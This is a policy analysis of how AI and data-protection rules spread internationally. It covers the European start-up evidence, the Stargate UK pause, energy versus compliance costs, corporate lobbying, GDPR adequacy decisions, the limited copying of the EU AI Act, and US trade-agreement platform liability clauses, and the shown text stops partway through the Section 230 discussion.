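According to a survey in Semafor's *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, one-third of European developers at small technology companies had removed or downgraded features to comply with requirements, while 60% had made no such changes. *Europe's AI overregulation* (Erixon, 2026) reports the economist Fredrik Erixon's own tally of 74 AI companies that had left Europe since spring 2024 because of overregulation, and another person's count of 136 start-ups. Neither count has a comparison group.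 Start-ups also leave for larger funding rounds or American customers, other start-ups move to Europe, and the companies counted left before most of the Act's duties applied.

Some economists reply that investors dislike uncertainty more than rules. *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), published by the Spanish research centre Funcas, defends prompt, clear implementation of the AI Act for this reason and warns that postponing key parts would weaken the EU's influence over global standards. It adds that the benefits depend on reforms to Europe's capital markets.

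Evidence from crypto-asset regulation gives some support to this reply. Santos, Martins and Soares (2026) compared European cryptocurrency start-ups subject to the EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation with similar companies in California, Hong Kong and Singapore from 2021 to mid-2025. They found that the regulation raised quarterly venture funding by 7 to 9%. Late-stage funding rose by 14 to 17%, while early-stage funding did not change significantly. But the regulation replaced different national regimes with one licence valid across the EU, so complying could give a company access to new markets. A country that adds AI duties where it had none does not give companies this benefit. Hong Kong and Singapore were also changing their crypto rules during those years, which makes them imperfect controls.

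The GDPR and crypto results are compatible. Both suggest that investors respond to how predictable a rule is as well as how strict it is, and that young companies benefit least. Permissive rules can be unpredictable too. Britain has no general AI law, but its unsettled copyright rules were part of the explanation when its best-known AI project stalled.

### The £31 billion of pledges and Stargate UK

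On 16 September 2025, during President Trump's state visit, the British government announced that American technology companies would put £31 billion into the country's AI infrastructure. The announcement accompanied a non-binding technology memorandum between the two countries. UK government's *US-UK pact will boost advances in drug discovery* lists the pledges by company:

- Microsoft, £22 billion over four years, for infrastructure and "ongoing operations"
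- Google, £5 billion over two years, including research and a data centre at Waltham Cross that it was about to open
- CoreWeave, £1.5 billion
- Salesforce, £1.4 billion, extending a commitment from 2023
- AI Pathfinder, over £1 billion
- BlackRock, £500 million
- Scale AI, £39 million

The list adds up to about £31.4 billion only if it includes AI Pathfinder, which the press release describes as a UK-based company. Several items also pay for things the companies would have needed anyway. Google opened a data centre in September 2025 that it must have decided to build well before then. The announcement does not show how much of the total was new.

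Stargate UK, the most prominent project, is listed without a sum of money. OpenAI, Nvidia and the British data-centre company Nscale planned it for several sites, including Cobalt Park in north-east England. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) commits the company only to "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 of Nvidia's AI chips in early 2026, perhaps rising to 31,000. This means OpenAI will consider renting capacity that someone else builds, but has not committed to renting it.

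On 9 April 2026 OpenAI paused the project, saying it would go ahead once conditions "such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment.

Energy was a serious obstacle. According to daily.dev's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK*, industrial electricity cost more than four times as much in Britain as in the United States, and new sites faced a wait of three to eight years for a grid connection. National Technology News' *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK project over energy costs and regulation* reports that ministers had already accepted that Britain was unlikely to become a leading location for the huge data centres that train frontier models.

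Computer Weekly's *OpenAI 'pauses' Stargate UK* reports that "regulation" mainly meant copyright. The government had considered letting AI companies train models on protected works without permission, the creative industries had rejected the idea, and it was unclear what the law would become. But OpenAI had presented Stargate UK as a place to run finished models for British customers, so copyright law on training should matter much less there than at a site where models are trained.

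OpenAI's finances are another possible explanation for the pause. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) connects it to spending cuts ahead of a planned stock-market listing. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reports that, six days later, Microsoft took over capacity at Nscale's campus in Narvik, Norway, where OpenAI had held talks without reaching an agreement. Northern Norway has some of the cheapest electricity in Europe, so OpenAI would have had good reason to keep the Norwegian site if British prices and rules had been the main problem. Microsoft expanded in Norway even though the country has been preparing to apply the EU's AI Act.

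OpenAI stood by its other British plans after pausing Stargate UK, according to ITPro's *OpenAI hits the brakes on Stargate UK infrastructure project*. In February 2026, it had announced that London would host its largest research hub outside the United States. A country can suit researchers, who need offices and colleagues, but not data centres, which need cheap power. A Guardian investigation also suggested that the original commitment to Stargate UK was weak, as OpenAI apparently never visited a key site before announcing the project (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*).

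The same grid then delayed Microsoft's main British project with Nscale, a supercomputer at Loughton in Essex. It was to start with 50 megawatts and 23,040 Nvidia chips in early 2027. *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays* (Patrizio, 2026) reports that grid officials told Nscale not to expect power until the 2030s, and that Microsoft withdrew as the main customer in October 2026. Nobody involved blamed AI rules.

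Britain imposed no new duties on developers, as supporters of the competition argument recommend, and won large investment pledges, but this permissive approach did not help the projects that needed electricity.

### Electricity and compliance costs

A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours (100,000 kilowatts × 8,760 hours). If electricity costs 3 US cents more per kilowatt-hour in one country than in another, running the data centre there costs about $26 million more a year. The gap between Britain and the United States was wider. If an American site paid 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and a British one paid 32 cents, the British site would pay about $210 million more a year.

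Official estimates of the cost of complying with the AI Act are much lower. When the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it expected a supplier to spend €6,000 to €7,000 on compliance for a typical high-risk system and another €3,000 to €7,500 on having it checked. A supporting study put the cost of a new quality-management system at up to about €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. At the upper end, a company without an existing quality-management system would pay about €400,000 in the first year. The 3-cent difference in electricity prices is worth more than fifty times that.

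The Commission had a reason to make its proposal look cheap, and its estimates cover the rules for high-risk applications, not the later duties on general-purpose models. They also leave out fines, legal disputes and lost time. A rule that delayed the release of a leading model by three months could cost the developer far more than the gap in electricity costs.

Wholesale electricity prices don't matter to a start-up with ten employees and no data centre, but €400,000 might pay several engineers. This may be why the GDPR studies found the largest effects among new ventures. Light AI rules could plausibly attract start-ups while making almost no difference to where the largest companies put their servers.

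### Where a model runs and where its developer answers to the law

A developer can train a model in one country, run it in a second and sell it in a third, though ministers often talk about "AI investment" as a single decision. The rules that apply depend on which activities each country's law covers.

Suppose a Californian company trains a model in Texas and runs it in Norway for a hospital in Germany. Norwegian planning and energy law applies to the data centre. California's frontier-model law can apply to the developer, and the EU's AI Act applies because the customer is in Germany. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* in The Brussels Times explains that the Act covers suppliers outside the EU that sell into it. Moving the servers from Norway to Britain would change the company's electricity bill but not its duties under the AI Act.

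This weakens the second step of the race-to-the-bottom argument. Relaxing rules on developers does not make a country a cheaper place to run a model for customers elsewhere, and regulating sales does not drive away data centres. Some rules do depend on location, however. For example, copyright law usually applies where the copying takes place, so a company can avoid one country's limits on training data by training elsewhere.

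Location can matter to customers as well. OpenAI aimed Stargate UK at public services, finance and national security, where customers may want their data processed in Britain. In those markets, strict rules on where data can go may attract data centres. Whether frontier developers themselves would move is a separate question that depends on their staff, investors and home government.

### Lobbying on AI bills

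Companies can change a law by lobbying, without moving any of their business elsewhere. The best-documented case is the EU's AI Act. In September 2022, according to *Time* magazine, OpenAI sent European officials a paper arguing that its model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. The version of the Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk, and gave them separate, lighter duties. The organisers of a survey of 113 European start-ups and seven venture funds also shared their data with members of the Parliament, according to ActuIA, a French AI news site.

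In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules for the models that underlie AI products. Mistral, a French developer whose advisers included a former French digital minister, had pressed for lighter treatment. Companies failed to remove the binding duties from the final Act, but they influenced how those duties applied. The Act reserved the heavier duties for models above a very high threshold of training computation and exempted many open-source models from some of the paperwork. Mistral, which publishes many of its models openly, benefited from both provisions.

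In Brazil, technology companies and the national industry confederation campaigned against the stricter drafts of Bill 2338. Before the Senate passed the bill in December 2024, the rapporteur removed social media recommendation algorithms from the list of high-risk systems. The platforms wanted this change, but opposition senators had also asked for it, on the grounds that the clause would let the government interfere with speech online.

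American companies had less success in Congress. In 2025 Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta lobbied for a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and the House of Representatives put a ban into its budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Business did better at state level. Colorado replaced its AI law with a narrower one weeks before the original was due to take effect in June 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). A venture capitalist quoted by PYMNTS called the new bill "a massive improvement". Colorado's legislators were also facing a lawsuit and the threat of losing federal money, so it is uncertain how much companies influenced the change.

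Officials sometimes make the same argument as companies. Connecticut's chief innovation officer told legislators that compliance costs could lead businesses to move their operations elsewhere, according to *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork* by Engine, a group that represents start-ups. Testimony like this makes it hard to separate lobbying from competition for investment, because a legislator who hears it may sincerely believe that the state is protecting jobs.

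### Regulatory competition and capture

*AI regulation* (Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) combines both mechanisms in one model. A government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies comply or evade, the regulator decides whether to pursue the evaders, and a company that finds the rules too costly can withdraw from the market. The result is no regulation, compliance, partial evasion, or withdrawal.

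Governments compete for AI companies, and the companies use the differences between countries to bargain. Lancieri and colleagues describe four possible global results. Countries may tolerate each other's different rules, agree on common ones, adopt the rules of the strictest large market, or split into separate systems. The researchers expect a version of the split, in which countries insist on their own rules for computing infrastructure and training data and cooperate only where they benefit. They worry most that rules will converge because companies have persuaded governments everywhere to leave them alone.

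They call this capture, meaning that national rules reflect mainly what companies want. Their examples include Mistral's partial success in the EU, the American technology industry, and Ireland's privacy regulator, which they say the large platforms captured to hold off enforcement of the GDPR. Unlike a government competing to win investment for its country, a captured government relaxes a rule because a company has influence over the minister, even if the rule would not have affected where anyone invested.

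Competition for investment and capture by companies can produce the same permissive rules, but the rules should spread in different patterns. If governments compete, rules should loosen mainly among rivals for the same investment. If companies capture governments, similar exemptions should appear wherever the same companies lobby, including in countries that do not compete with each other. This would still count as diffusion, even though officials in those countries might never have read one another's laws, but a model weighted by trade rivalry would miss it.

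Evidence up to late 2026 suggests that competition for investment has played a limited role in the spread of permissive AI rules. Ministers often cite it, and some investors, especially those who fund start-ups, respond to rules. For the largest projects, power supply and the companies' own finances have mattered more than AI rules. Company pressure has most clearly affected the wording of bills.

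## Why data protection spread a strict model and the EU AI Act has spread less

Data protection is the main example of strict rules spreading between countries, which would rarely happen if governments competed for investment mainly by relaxing their rules. Most countries now have a privacy law, and many borrow from the European Union's, even though the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) carries large fines and put off some investors. In 2024 the EU's governments said that the AI Act could also "set a global standard", but few countries have copied much of it so far.

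### From Sweden to 172 countries

Sweden passed the first national data privacy law in 1973. Fewer than ten countries had one by the end of that decade, nearly all in Western Europe. In 1981 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the EU, opened the first binding treaty on the subject, Convention 108, for signature. The EU adopted its Data Protection Directive in 1995 and replaced it with the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018.

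In *172 Countries with Data Privacy Laws* (2025), the Australian law professor Graham Greenleaf counted 172 countries with such laws by March 2025, up from his earlier totals of about 132 in 2017–2018 and 145 in 2021. An average of 3.3 countries a year have passed their first such law since 1973, and 5.4 a year since 2020. Of the roughly 200 countries that could have passed one, about 55 had not done so by 2021, and about a tenth of those 55 then did so each year. National AI strategies have spread at 6 to 7% a year.

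The rising rate at which countries adopt data privacy laws is consistent with diffusion, but the growth of online trade could also explain it. Fewer countries now remain without such a law. Greenleaf's *Global data privacy laws 2025* (2025) counts 12 new adopters in 2023–2024 and concludes that revisions of existing laws now matter more than new laws.

Not every law on the list copies the EU's, but Greenleaf told the news service MLex for *The GDPR at five* that up to 67 countries outside Europe show significant GDPR influence. Some laws clearly borrow from the EU. According to CNIL's *The European model*, the Republic of Congo's 2019 law combines the GDPR with an older EU directive on electronic communications. China's 2021 privacy law has a clause much like the EU's limits on sending data abroad.

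### How a country earns an adequacy decision

The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data out of the EU, but the European Commission can lift most of the restrictions for a country by deciding that its law protects data adequately. This gave the EU something to offer in return for a strict law. The European Commission's *Adequacy decisions* sets out the formal stages, which come after the country's own preparations.

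1. The country passes a law whose protection is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, a standard that the EU's highest court set in 2015. Brazil had to offer enforceable rights, an independent supervisory authority and limits on officials' access to data, according to LexisNexis' *Commission adopts adequacy decision on Brazil's data protection regime*.
2. The Commission examines the law and proposes a decision.
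3. The European Data Protection Board, which consists mainly of the EU's national privacy regulators, gives an opinion.
4. Representatives of the member states approve the proposal.
5. The Commission adopts the decision. The European Parliament and the member states' governments can later ask it to amend or withdraw it.

The formal adequacy procedure can be quick. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital laws, records that the Commission opened Brazil's procedure in September 2025, received the Board's opinion in November and adopted the decision on 26 January 2026. Brazil's law had been in force since 2020, so most of the wait came before the procedure opened. Brazil recognised the EU's rules in return. Duball reports in *Brazil, EU finalize adequacy agreement* that the Commission will review its decision every four years, as it does for its 16 others.

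Companies in an approved country save paperwork. Without that approval, a European company that sends data abroad usually needs standard contractual clauses, a template that the Commission writes. Multinationals can instead write binding rules for transfers within their own group, but national regulators must approve them. A company can sometimes ask each person for consent, but this is impractical on a large scale. Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Trade, Data Protection and EU Adequacy Decisions*, note that companies may have to hire specialists and draft new clauses whenever their use of the data changes. These costs are hardest on small companies.

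To estimate how adequacy affects digital trade, Ferracane and colleagues used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from their size and the barriers between them. Their version also accounts for lasting differences between each pair of countries. They found that digital trade with the EU was 6 to 14% higher after an adequacy decision. Approved countries also traded more with one another, and about 7% of digital trade, measured by value added, shifted towards the group.

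The result comes mostly from the United States, so it is a weak guide to what a smaller country would gain, although separate estimates for Argentina and New Zealand were positive, and Argentina's was large. Growing trade may also have led to approval, rather than the other way round. *EU adequacy assessments* (*Common Market Law Review*, 2025) concludes from past decisions that the Commission took trade into account and approved some countries whose protection fell short. If it favoured partners whose trade with the EU was already growing, the model overstates the benefit.

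The European Commission made allowances for the United States, but the EU's highest court twice overruled it. Because the United States has no general federal privacy law, the Commission approved schemes that covered only companies that promised to follow certain principles. About 4,500 companies joined the first, Safe Harbor, and 5,300 joined the second, Privacy Shield. The court struck down Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020 because American authorities had too much access to the data. A third scheme has been in place since 2023. The campaign group noyb argues in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* that a 2026 ruling against the independence of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices the scheme, undermines it too.

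Scholars and lobbyists disagree about how much pressure the EU's adequacy process puts on other countries. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) says the EU gets other countries to adopt its rules without meaningful dialogue. The American law professor Paul Schwartz (2019) studied several negotiations and found that the two sides bargained, and that different countries took different routes to approval. He also attributes the spread of the EU's model partly to the appeal of its ideas and to how easily other legislatures can adapt a single, comprehensive law. Both accounts may be right about different countries, since Japan and the United States could negotiate, while a small African economy has less to bargain with.

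### The lighter APEC alternative

Governments that wanted data to flow without a European-style law had another option. In 2011 the leaders of APEC's 21 economies endorsed the Cross-Border Privacy Rules, under which an approved private or public body, called an accountability agent, checks a company's privacy practices against about 50 requirements. Companies that pass are certified, and the regulator in a company's home country can act if the company breaks its promises. A participating government needs a privacy regulator that can do this, but it doesn't need to pass a comprehensive privacy law.

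| | EU adequacy | APEC Cross-Border Privacy Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Usually a whole country | One company at a time |
| Who judges | European Commission, with the Board and member states | Accountability agents |
| What the country needs | Law essentially equivalent to the EU's | Regulator that can enforce companies' promises |
| Members | 17 decisions by January 2026 | 9 economies |
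| What companies gain | Free transfers from the EU | Certificate, with legal effect in a few countries |

The nine economies are the United States, Canada, Mexico, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Taiwan, Australia and the Philippines. Several, including Canada and Mexico, joined without appointing a domestic agent to certify companies. After a decade, only several dozen companies held certificates, most of them American. Privacy Shield, which also relied on companies' promises, had attracted thousands of companies in four years because it let them receive personal data from Europe. Few countries besides Japan and Singapore accept an APEC certificate as legal grounds for a data transfer.

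In 2022 the participants set up a separate forum to open the scheme to countries outside APEC, and Britain became an associate the next year. Countries can belong to both systems, as Japan, South Korea and Canada do. But when the Commission approved Japan in 2019, it barred Japanese companies from relying on APEC certificates when they passed European data to a third country. Companies that handled data from both sides therefore had to follow the stricter rules.

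### Why governments copied

Hope of an adequacy decision cannot directly explain most of the laws. The GDPR applies in 30 of the 172 countries Greenleaf counts. Fewer than one in eight of the other 142 or so has an adequacy decision. No African country has one, although 42 of the continent's 54 countries had a data protection law or bill by May 2023.

*The Political Economy of Data Protection Laws* (McNicholas and Crum, 2024) investigates how these laws spread by comparing the short word sequences in each pair of laws. It uses the same measure as the study of AI registers but reverses the scale, so identical texts score 0 and texts with nothing in common score 1. For comparison, India's Companies Act of 1956, a known copy of Britain's, scores 0.541 against the original, while two unrelated American and German tax provisions score 0.926. Pairs of data protection laws average 0.752, and about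 14% score below 0.69, the cut-off for calling two laws similar.

The most similar pairs of data protection laws were only 3.5 years apart on average, compared with more than eight years for a set of gambling agreements and 28 or more for bills of rights. McNicholas and Crum take the short gap as a sign of imitation rather than learning. It is weaker evidence of imitation than it looks, because laws drafted soon after the GDPR would resemble one another if they all drew on its text, whatever their drafters' motives. But it is evidence against the idea that governments waited to see whether privacy had improved.

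McNicholas and Crum also found that neighbouring countries' laws resemble each other more than they resemble the GDPR. Antigua and Barbuda and Barbados both allow companies to process data to administer justice and to carry out functions that a law gives someone. The GDPR's list of lawful reasons has neither phrase, but Britain's Data Protection Act of 1998 had both, so Caribbean drafters probably worked from a British model or from each other. But Zambia's law requires a risk assessment in three situations that closely match the GDPR's, while neighbouring Zimbabwe's requires none.

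Case studies find a mixture of motives for following the GDPR. Boshe and Goberna Caride's *Is the Brussels Effect Creating a New Legal Order* describes a 2018 court case in Kenya in which one side argued that Kenyans were exposed if they failed to meet the GDPR's requirements. The next year, Parliament passed an Act that closely resembles the GDPR. Mauritius revised its law partly to comply with the GDPR and to protect its reputation as a safe, democratic country. Nigerian guidance tells officials to consult the GDPR where the national rules are silent.

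Data protection in Latin America began before the EU had a directive. In the 1980s, Guatemala and Brazil gave citizens a constitutional right to see and correct data held about them. The right grew out of military rule, when families needed state records to search for missing relatives. Later laws, written for digital trade, moved closer to the GDPR. The Dominican Republic's constitutional court rejected a GDPR-like law because it stopped people from using their rights against intelligence agencies' databases. A government that borrows the EU's text can still weaken protection its citizens already had.

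Many copies of the strict data protection model are incomplete. Boshe and Goberna Caride report that Algeria, Egypt and Mauritania left transparency out of their basic principles, and that Nigeria omitted the rules requiring companies to collect only the data they need and use it only for the stated purpose. Some governments passed laws long before they could enforce them. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that Ecuador and Indonesia have only recently created agencies to enforce their laws.

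An independent regulator is a condition of adequacy, so a government that mainly wanted the trade benefit would be unlikely to leave creating one until last. Delays like these fit imitation better than a trade motive. Adequacy seems to have mattered more for countries that trade heavily in data with Europe or were close to meeting the standard. Kenya may now be one of them. The European Commission's *Joint press statement by Michael McGrath* (2026) describes progress in November towards mutual recognition with Kenya, seven years after the country passed its Act.

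### The two Brussels effects

The law professor Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules abroad through the size of the EU market and the EU's reputation as a regulator. She calls the effect de facto when companies apply EU rules to all their customers because one global standard is simpler than several, as Google, Apple and Netflix did when they changed their global privacy policies to fit EU law. She calls it de jure when governments copy the rules into their own law, as Kenya did in its Act.

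The de facto effect occurs when companies apply an EU rule worldwide. A company does this if keeping a separate version for the EU would cost more than the profit it would lose by applying the rule to everyone else.

Suppose an EU rule requires a developer to run $5 million of safety tests on a model before releasing it. Training a second model for other markets would cost $200 million, so the developer tests the one model and sells it everywhere. Now suppose the EU bans software that reads employees' emotions. A vendor can switch the feature off for European customers for $100,000, while dropping it everywhere would cost $20 million, so it keeps selling the feature elsewhere.

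Even for privacy, most American online services gave their European customers more protection than their American ones instead of applying one standard to all, so the GDPR's effect on companies was narrower than the well-known cases suggest.

Ben Crum's *Brussels effect or experimentalism* (2025) sets out the conditions that make the EU an effective rule-setter. The table applies them to the AI Act.

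| Condition | Data protection | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Large market | Yes | Yes, though some companies delay products in Europe |
| Capacity to regulate | National authorities with decades of experience | New AI Office, unfinished technical standards |
| Strict rules | Yes | Yes, but the EU has postponed many of them |
| Companies cannot escape by moving | Yes, for data on people in the EU | Yes, for sales in the EU |
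| One version is cheaper than several | Sometimes | For training a model, but seldom for its uses |

The last condition is more likely to hold for some of the Act's duties than for others. Duties on general-purpose models, such as documenting training or testing for severe risks, apply to a product that is expensive to build in two versions, so developers are likely to comply once for all markets. Duties on high-risk uses apply to a particular hiring tool or credit-scoring system, and its supplier can keep separate documentation and logs and provide human review for European customers only.

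Crum adds that the AI market may not concentrate around a few giants as the internet economy did. If so, many suppliers would be small firms that sell mostly at home and have no reason to consider EU rules. He also notes a difference that favours the Act. Customers cannot easily tell whether an AI product is safe, so companies may want strict regulation to earn their trust.

### What companies outside the EU have done

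Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) reports Thomson Reuters Foundation data on 2,973 companies. Of those that mention the AI Act when describing how they govern AI, 47% are headquartered outside the EU. The study calls the effect "not yet broad-based".

The Act binds any of these companies that sell into the EU, although Euronews presents them as having no legal obligation to follow it. Citing a law doesn't show that a company applies it worldwide. To show a de facto effect, researchers would have to compare what a company does for customers inside and outside the EU. The Brussels Times reports that some American companies have resisted EU digital rules by building separate versions of their products for Europe, although it says the new data are a sign that the Brussels effect may be returning.

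In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice that developers of large models can use to meet their duties under the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Developers normally test a model before releasing it anywhere, so the safety chapter is the part of the code most likely to affect users outside Europe.

### What governments have copied

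Norway is adopting the whole Act because it belongs to the European Economic Area, whose members adopt much of EU law. Governments elsewhere have used parts of the Act.

| Provision of the AI Act | Governments with something similar |
|---|---|
| Risk classes | Vietnam, Peru, Brazil (bill), South Korea (one "high-impact" class) |
| Banned uses | Kazakhstan, Brazil (bill) |
| Checks before a high-risk system goes on sale | Vietnam |
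| Extra duties above a threshold of training computation | South Korea |
| Fines based on turnover | Brazil (bill) |

Provisions that resemble the EU's can have other sources. South Korea's computing threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's and the same as the one in President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI. Korean officials seem to have used the EU's structure with the American threshold.

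Anda Bologa of CEPA, a think tank in Washington, notes that South Korea also left out the EU's demanding inspections before launch. Developers there review their own risks and can seek outside certification. She names Peru as the clearest follower, with two laws that echo the Act, but analysts doubt that Peru has the staff to enforce them. Canada's similar bill lapsed in January 2025. Switzerland decided to amend its existing laws to join the Council of Europe's AI treaty. Vietnam and Kazakhstan passed their laws after Bologa wrote, so the list of partial followers has grown, mostly among countries without a leading AI developer.

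### Why few governments followed

Bologa collects several explanations, including one from Ugo Pagallo of the University of Turin, who blames the Act's complexity because it combines product-safety checks, tests for fundamental rights and voluntary codes in one text. But the GDPR is also long and hard to read, so governments copied a simplified version. Complexity may have kept governments from copying the whole AI Act, but it did not stop them from taking the parts they liked.

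A second explanation is timing. Marco Almada and Anca Radu of the University of Luxembourg argue that the EU went ahead of international work at the OECD, the G7 and the Council of Europe. By contrast, the 1995 data protection directive came 14 years after Convention 108, when many governments already agreed on the principles. Governments also see AI mainly as an opportunity, whereas few see privacy violations that way. Separately, Almada and Radu doubt that wider copying would be welcome, because they think the Act's product-safety approach protects fundamental rights poorly.

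A third reason the AI Act has spread less is cost. Under the Act, a supplier must pay for documentation and sometimes an auditor before it earns anything, while Britain and Japan let companies release a product and correct it later. Ministers in countries with many start-ups have the most reason to worry about this expense.

The AI Act also lacks a reward like adequacy. A Korean company that sells a hiring tool in Germany must meet the Act in full regardless of Korean law, so copying the Act would give Korean exporters little beyond practice at complying. The closest equivalent is a provision that lets testing bodies in other countries certify products for the EU if their governments sign an agreement, but it does not recognise those countries' laws.

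Japan and South Korea come close to a natural test of this explanation. Both depend on trade with the EU, and both changed their privacy rules while seeking adequacy decisions. Japan added special protections for European data before its decision in 2019, and South Korea made its privacy regulator independent before its own in 2021. On AI, where the EU offered no such reward, Japan chose a law without penalties and South Korea one with very small fines. American pressure was also stronger by 2025, and governments could choose among light templates from Singapore, Britain and the OECD, whereas the GDPR had no comprehensive rival. Still, the missing reward best explains why both governments followed the EU on privacy but not on AI.

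Defenders of the Act reply that it is too early to judge. Six years after Sweden's data protection law, fewer than ten countries had followed, and the AI Act is little more than two years old. Bologa thinks that one widely reported failure of an AI system could lead politicians to look for a ready-made law. Large companies might also build a single version of their products to EU specifications, which would pass the requirements on to their suppliers. But data protection spread slowly at first partly because few countries had computers that held personal data on a large scale. Governments everywhere already face AI, and dozens have chosen an initial approach that they would have to reverse to follow the EU.

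Crum suggests viewing the outcome instead as what he calls experimentalist governance, in which no government sets the rules for the others. Each tries its own approach, watches the rest and copies selectively, and the EU also copies from others. The evidence fits this account better than a race with one winner. The EU took its definition of AI from the OECD and its sandboxes from British financial regulation, and countries such as South Korea have adopted parts of the Act.

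### The Digital Omnibus

The EU has also revised its own model. In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which included a delay to the AI Act. The Commission argued that technical standards were late and that some member states had not yet appointed the authorities to apply the rules, and it promised to cut administrative costs. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, based on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups, also found significant practical hurdles. American officials and European companies were pressing for relief at the time, so the Commission may have had other reasons too.

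The EU's institutions reached a political agreement in May 2026. The resulting law, Regulation 2026/1744, postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, to December 2027. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most high-risk duties were due to apply, according to Ethisphere (2026), an American company that advises on business ethics.

The sixteen-month delay leaves much of the Act in place. According to the consultancy EWSolutions (2026), it did not change the start dates for the transparency duties or for enforcement against providers of general-purpose models. Both took effect in August 2026. In *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*, the commentator Markus Brinsa (2026) writes that enforcement priorities and recent AI incidents were on the agenda for a September meeting of the European AI Board, where national officials coordinate. The delay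 postpones the duties that companies can most easily confine to Europe, while the duties on general-purpose models, which are more likely to change what developers do everywhere, are in force.

The EU's delay of its high-risk rules may matter more to governments. Opponents of Brazil's AI bill can now argue that even the EU found these rules too hard to apply on time, and a ministry that wants to copy them will have no results to study before 2028.

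The Commission's package also included proposals to reform the GDPR (TerraLex, *Global Trends in Privacy and Data Protection 2026*, 2026). If the EU relaxes the GDPR, countries such as Brazil that tightened their laws to match it could end up with stricter rules than the EU has. Adequacy requirements would not stop them from loosening their laws to the new level, since the Commission requires only protection equivalent to the EU's.

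## Trade agreements that carried platform liability and source-code rules

The European Union offered other countries easier data transfers in return for strict privacy laws. The United States used its trade agreements in a similar way, offering lower tariffs to countries that copied its internet rules. Its partners first accepted safe harbours, which shield online platforms from liability, and later source-code clauses, which stop governments from demanding a program's code as a condition of market access. The first safe harbour clauses are more than twenty years old, so there is a long record of what countries did after signing them.

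### From statute to treaty

A domestic rule becomes another country's duty in five steps.

1. A legislature passes the rule at home.
2. Trade negotiators rewrite it as treaty text and propose it to each new partner.
3. The partner accepts the text as part of a package. Its parliament usually votes on the whole agreement, so rejecting one clause would mean giving up the tariff cuts too.
4. The partner changes its law, or argues that its existing law already complies.
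5. The exporting government checks the result. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) publishes a yearly list of countries whose protection of intellectual property it considers inadequate, and it can go on to open a dispute or raise tariffs.

Lerman (2015), in *Impact of Free Trade Agreements on Internet Policy*, counted 16 agreements with internet provisions in force in Latin America. The American ones use almost the same words on platform liability, which is enough, even without a statistical test, to show that the rule spread.

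A partner can also change the template. American negotiators first asked Chile to adopt a global policy for disputes over internet domain names. Chile already had its own arbitrators, and the managers of its domain system objected. The final text required only a procedure "based on the principles" of the global policy, and later American agreements seem to have copied that wording. Costa Rica, Honduras and the Dominican Republic had no system of their own, so they assigned these disputes to a United Nations agency in Geneva, which had decided at most one from each country by 2015.

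### Copyright safe harbours

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 American law, lets a film studio that finds a pirated film on a video site send the site a notice. If the site removes the film quickly, it owes no damages for its user's infringement. The user can send a counter-notice, and no court has to be involved. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* describes this as an exchange in which platforms cooperate with copyright owners and get protection from monetary liability.

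The United States wrote this system into agreements with Chile (2003), Australia, Morocco, Central America and the Dominican Republic (2004), Colombia and Peru (2006) and Panama (2007). Schruers testified to the US Senate that more than a dozen partners had accepted parts of the Act. Most of the Latin American texts are unusually detailed for treaties and specify how notices and counter-notices should work. The 2008 agreement between Chile and Australia covers the same subject in two paragraphs.

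Chile took seven years to pass its platform liability law. The government's first draft closely followed the American statute, but Congress insisted on due process, and under the final text a platform has to remove material only after a court order. A 2011 presidential decree in Costa Rica also required a court order. In Colombia, a bill that year went further than the trade agreement by letting internet providers disconnect subscribers accused of piracy, but it failed after campaigners organised against it. Ten Latin American countries had accepted the clause in agreements with the United States, but by September 2015 only Chile and Costa Rica had carried it out.

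Australia carried it out only in part. Its safe harbour left out most of the online services that American law covers, according to a comparison by the Australian Digital Alliance.

Copyright owners have complained about Chile ever since. IIPA (2025), an alliance of American copyright industries, says Chilean providers face no penalty for ignoring a takedown notice. IIPA's *2026 Special 301 Report on Copyright Protection and Enforcement* (2026) links the continued lack of effective remedies to falling subscriptions to licensed pay television. The International Trade Administration's *Chile Country Commercial Guide* describes commitments under the 2003 agreement as still unmet after twenty years. In April 2026, USTR (2026) kept Chile on its Priority Watch List, with China, Russia and three other countries, and put Colombia, Peru and Guatemala on a lower-priority list.

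Chile therefore kept platforms' protection from liability but dropped most of the duties they were supposed to take on in return. Its rule is lighter for platforms than the American original, and two decades of American complaints have not changed that.

### Section 230 in the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 American law, gives platforms stronger protection from liability. A person defamed in a post can sue its author but generally not the site, even if the site knew about the post. Sites do not need a takedown system to qualify. Another part of the law protects sites that remove material in good faith.

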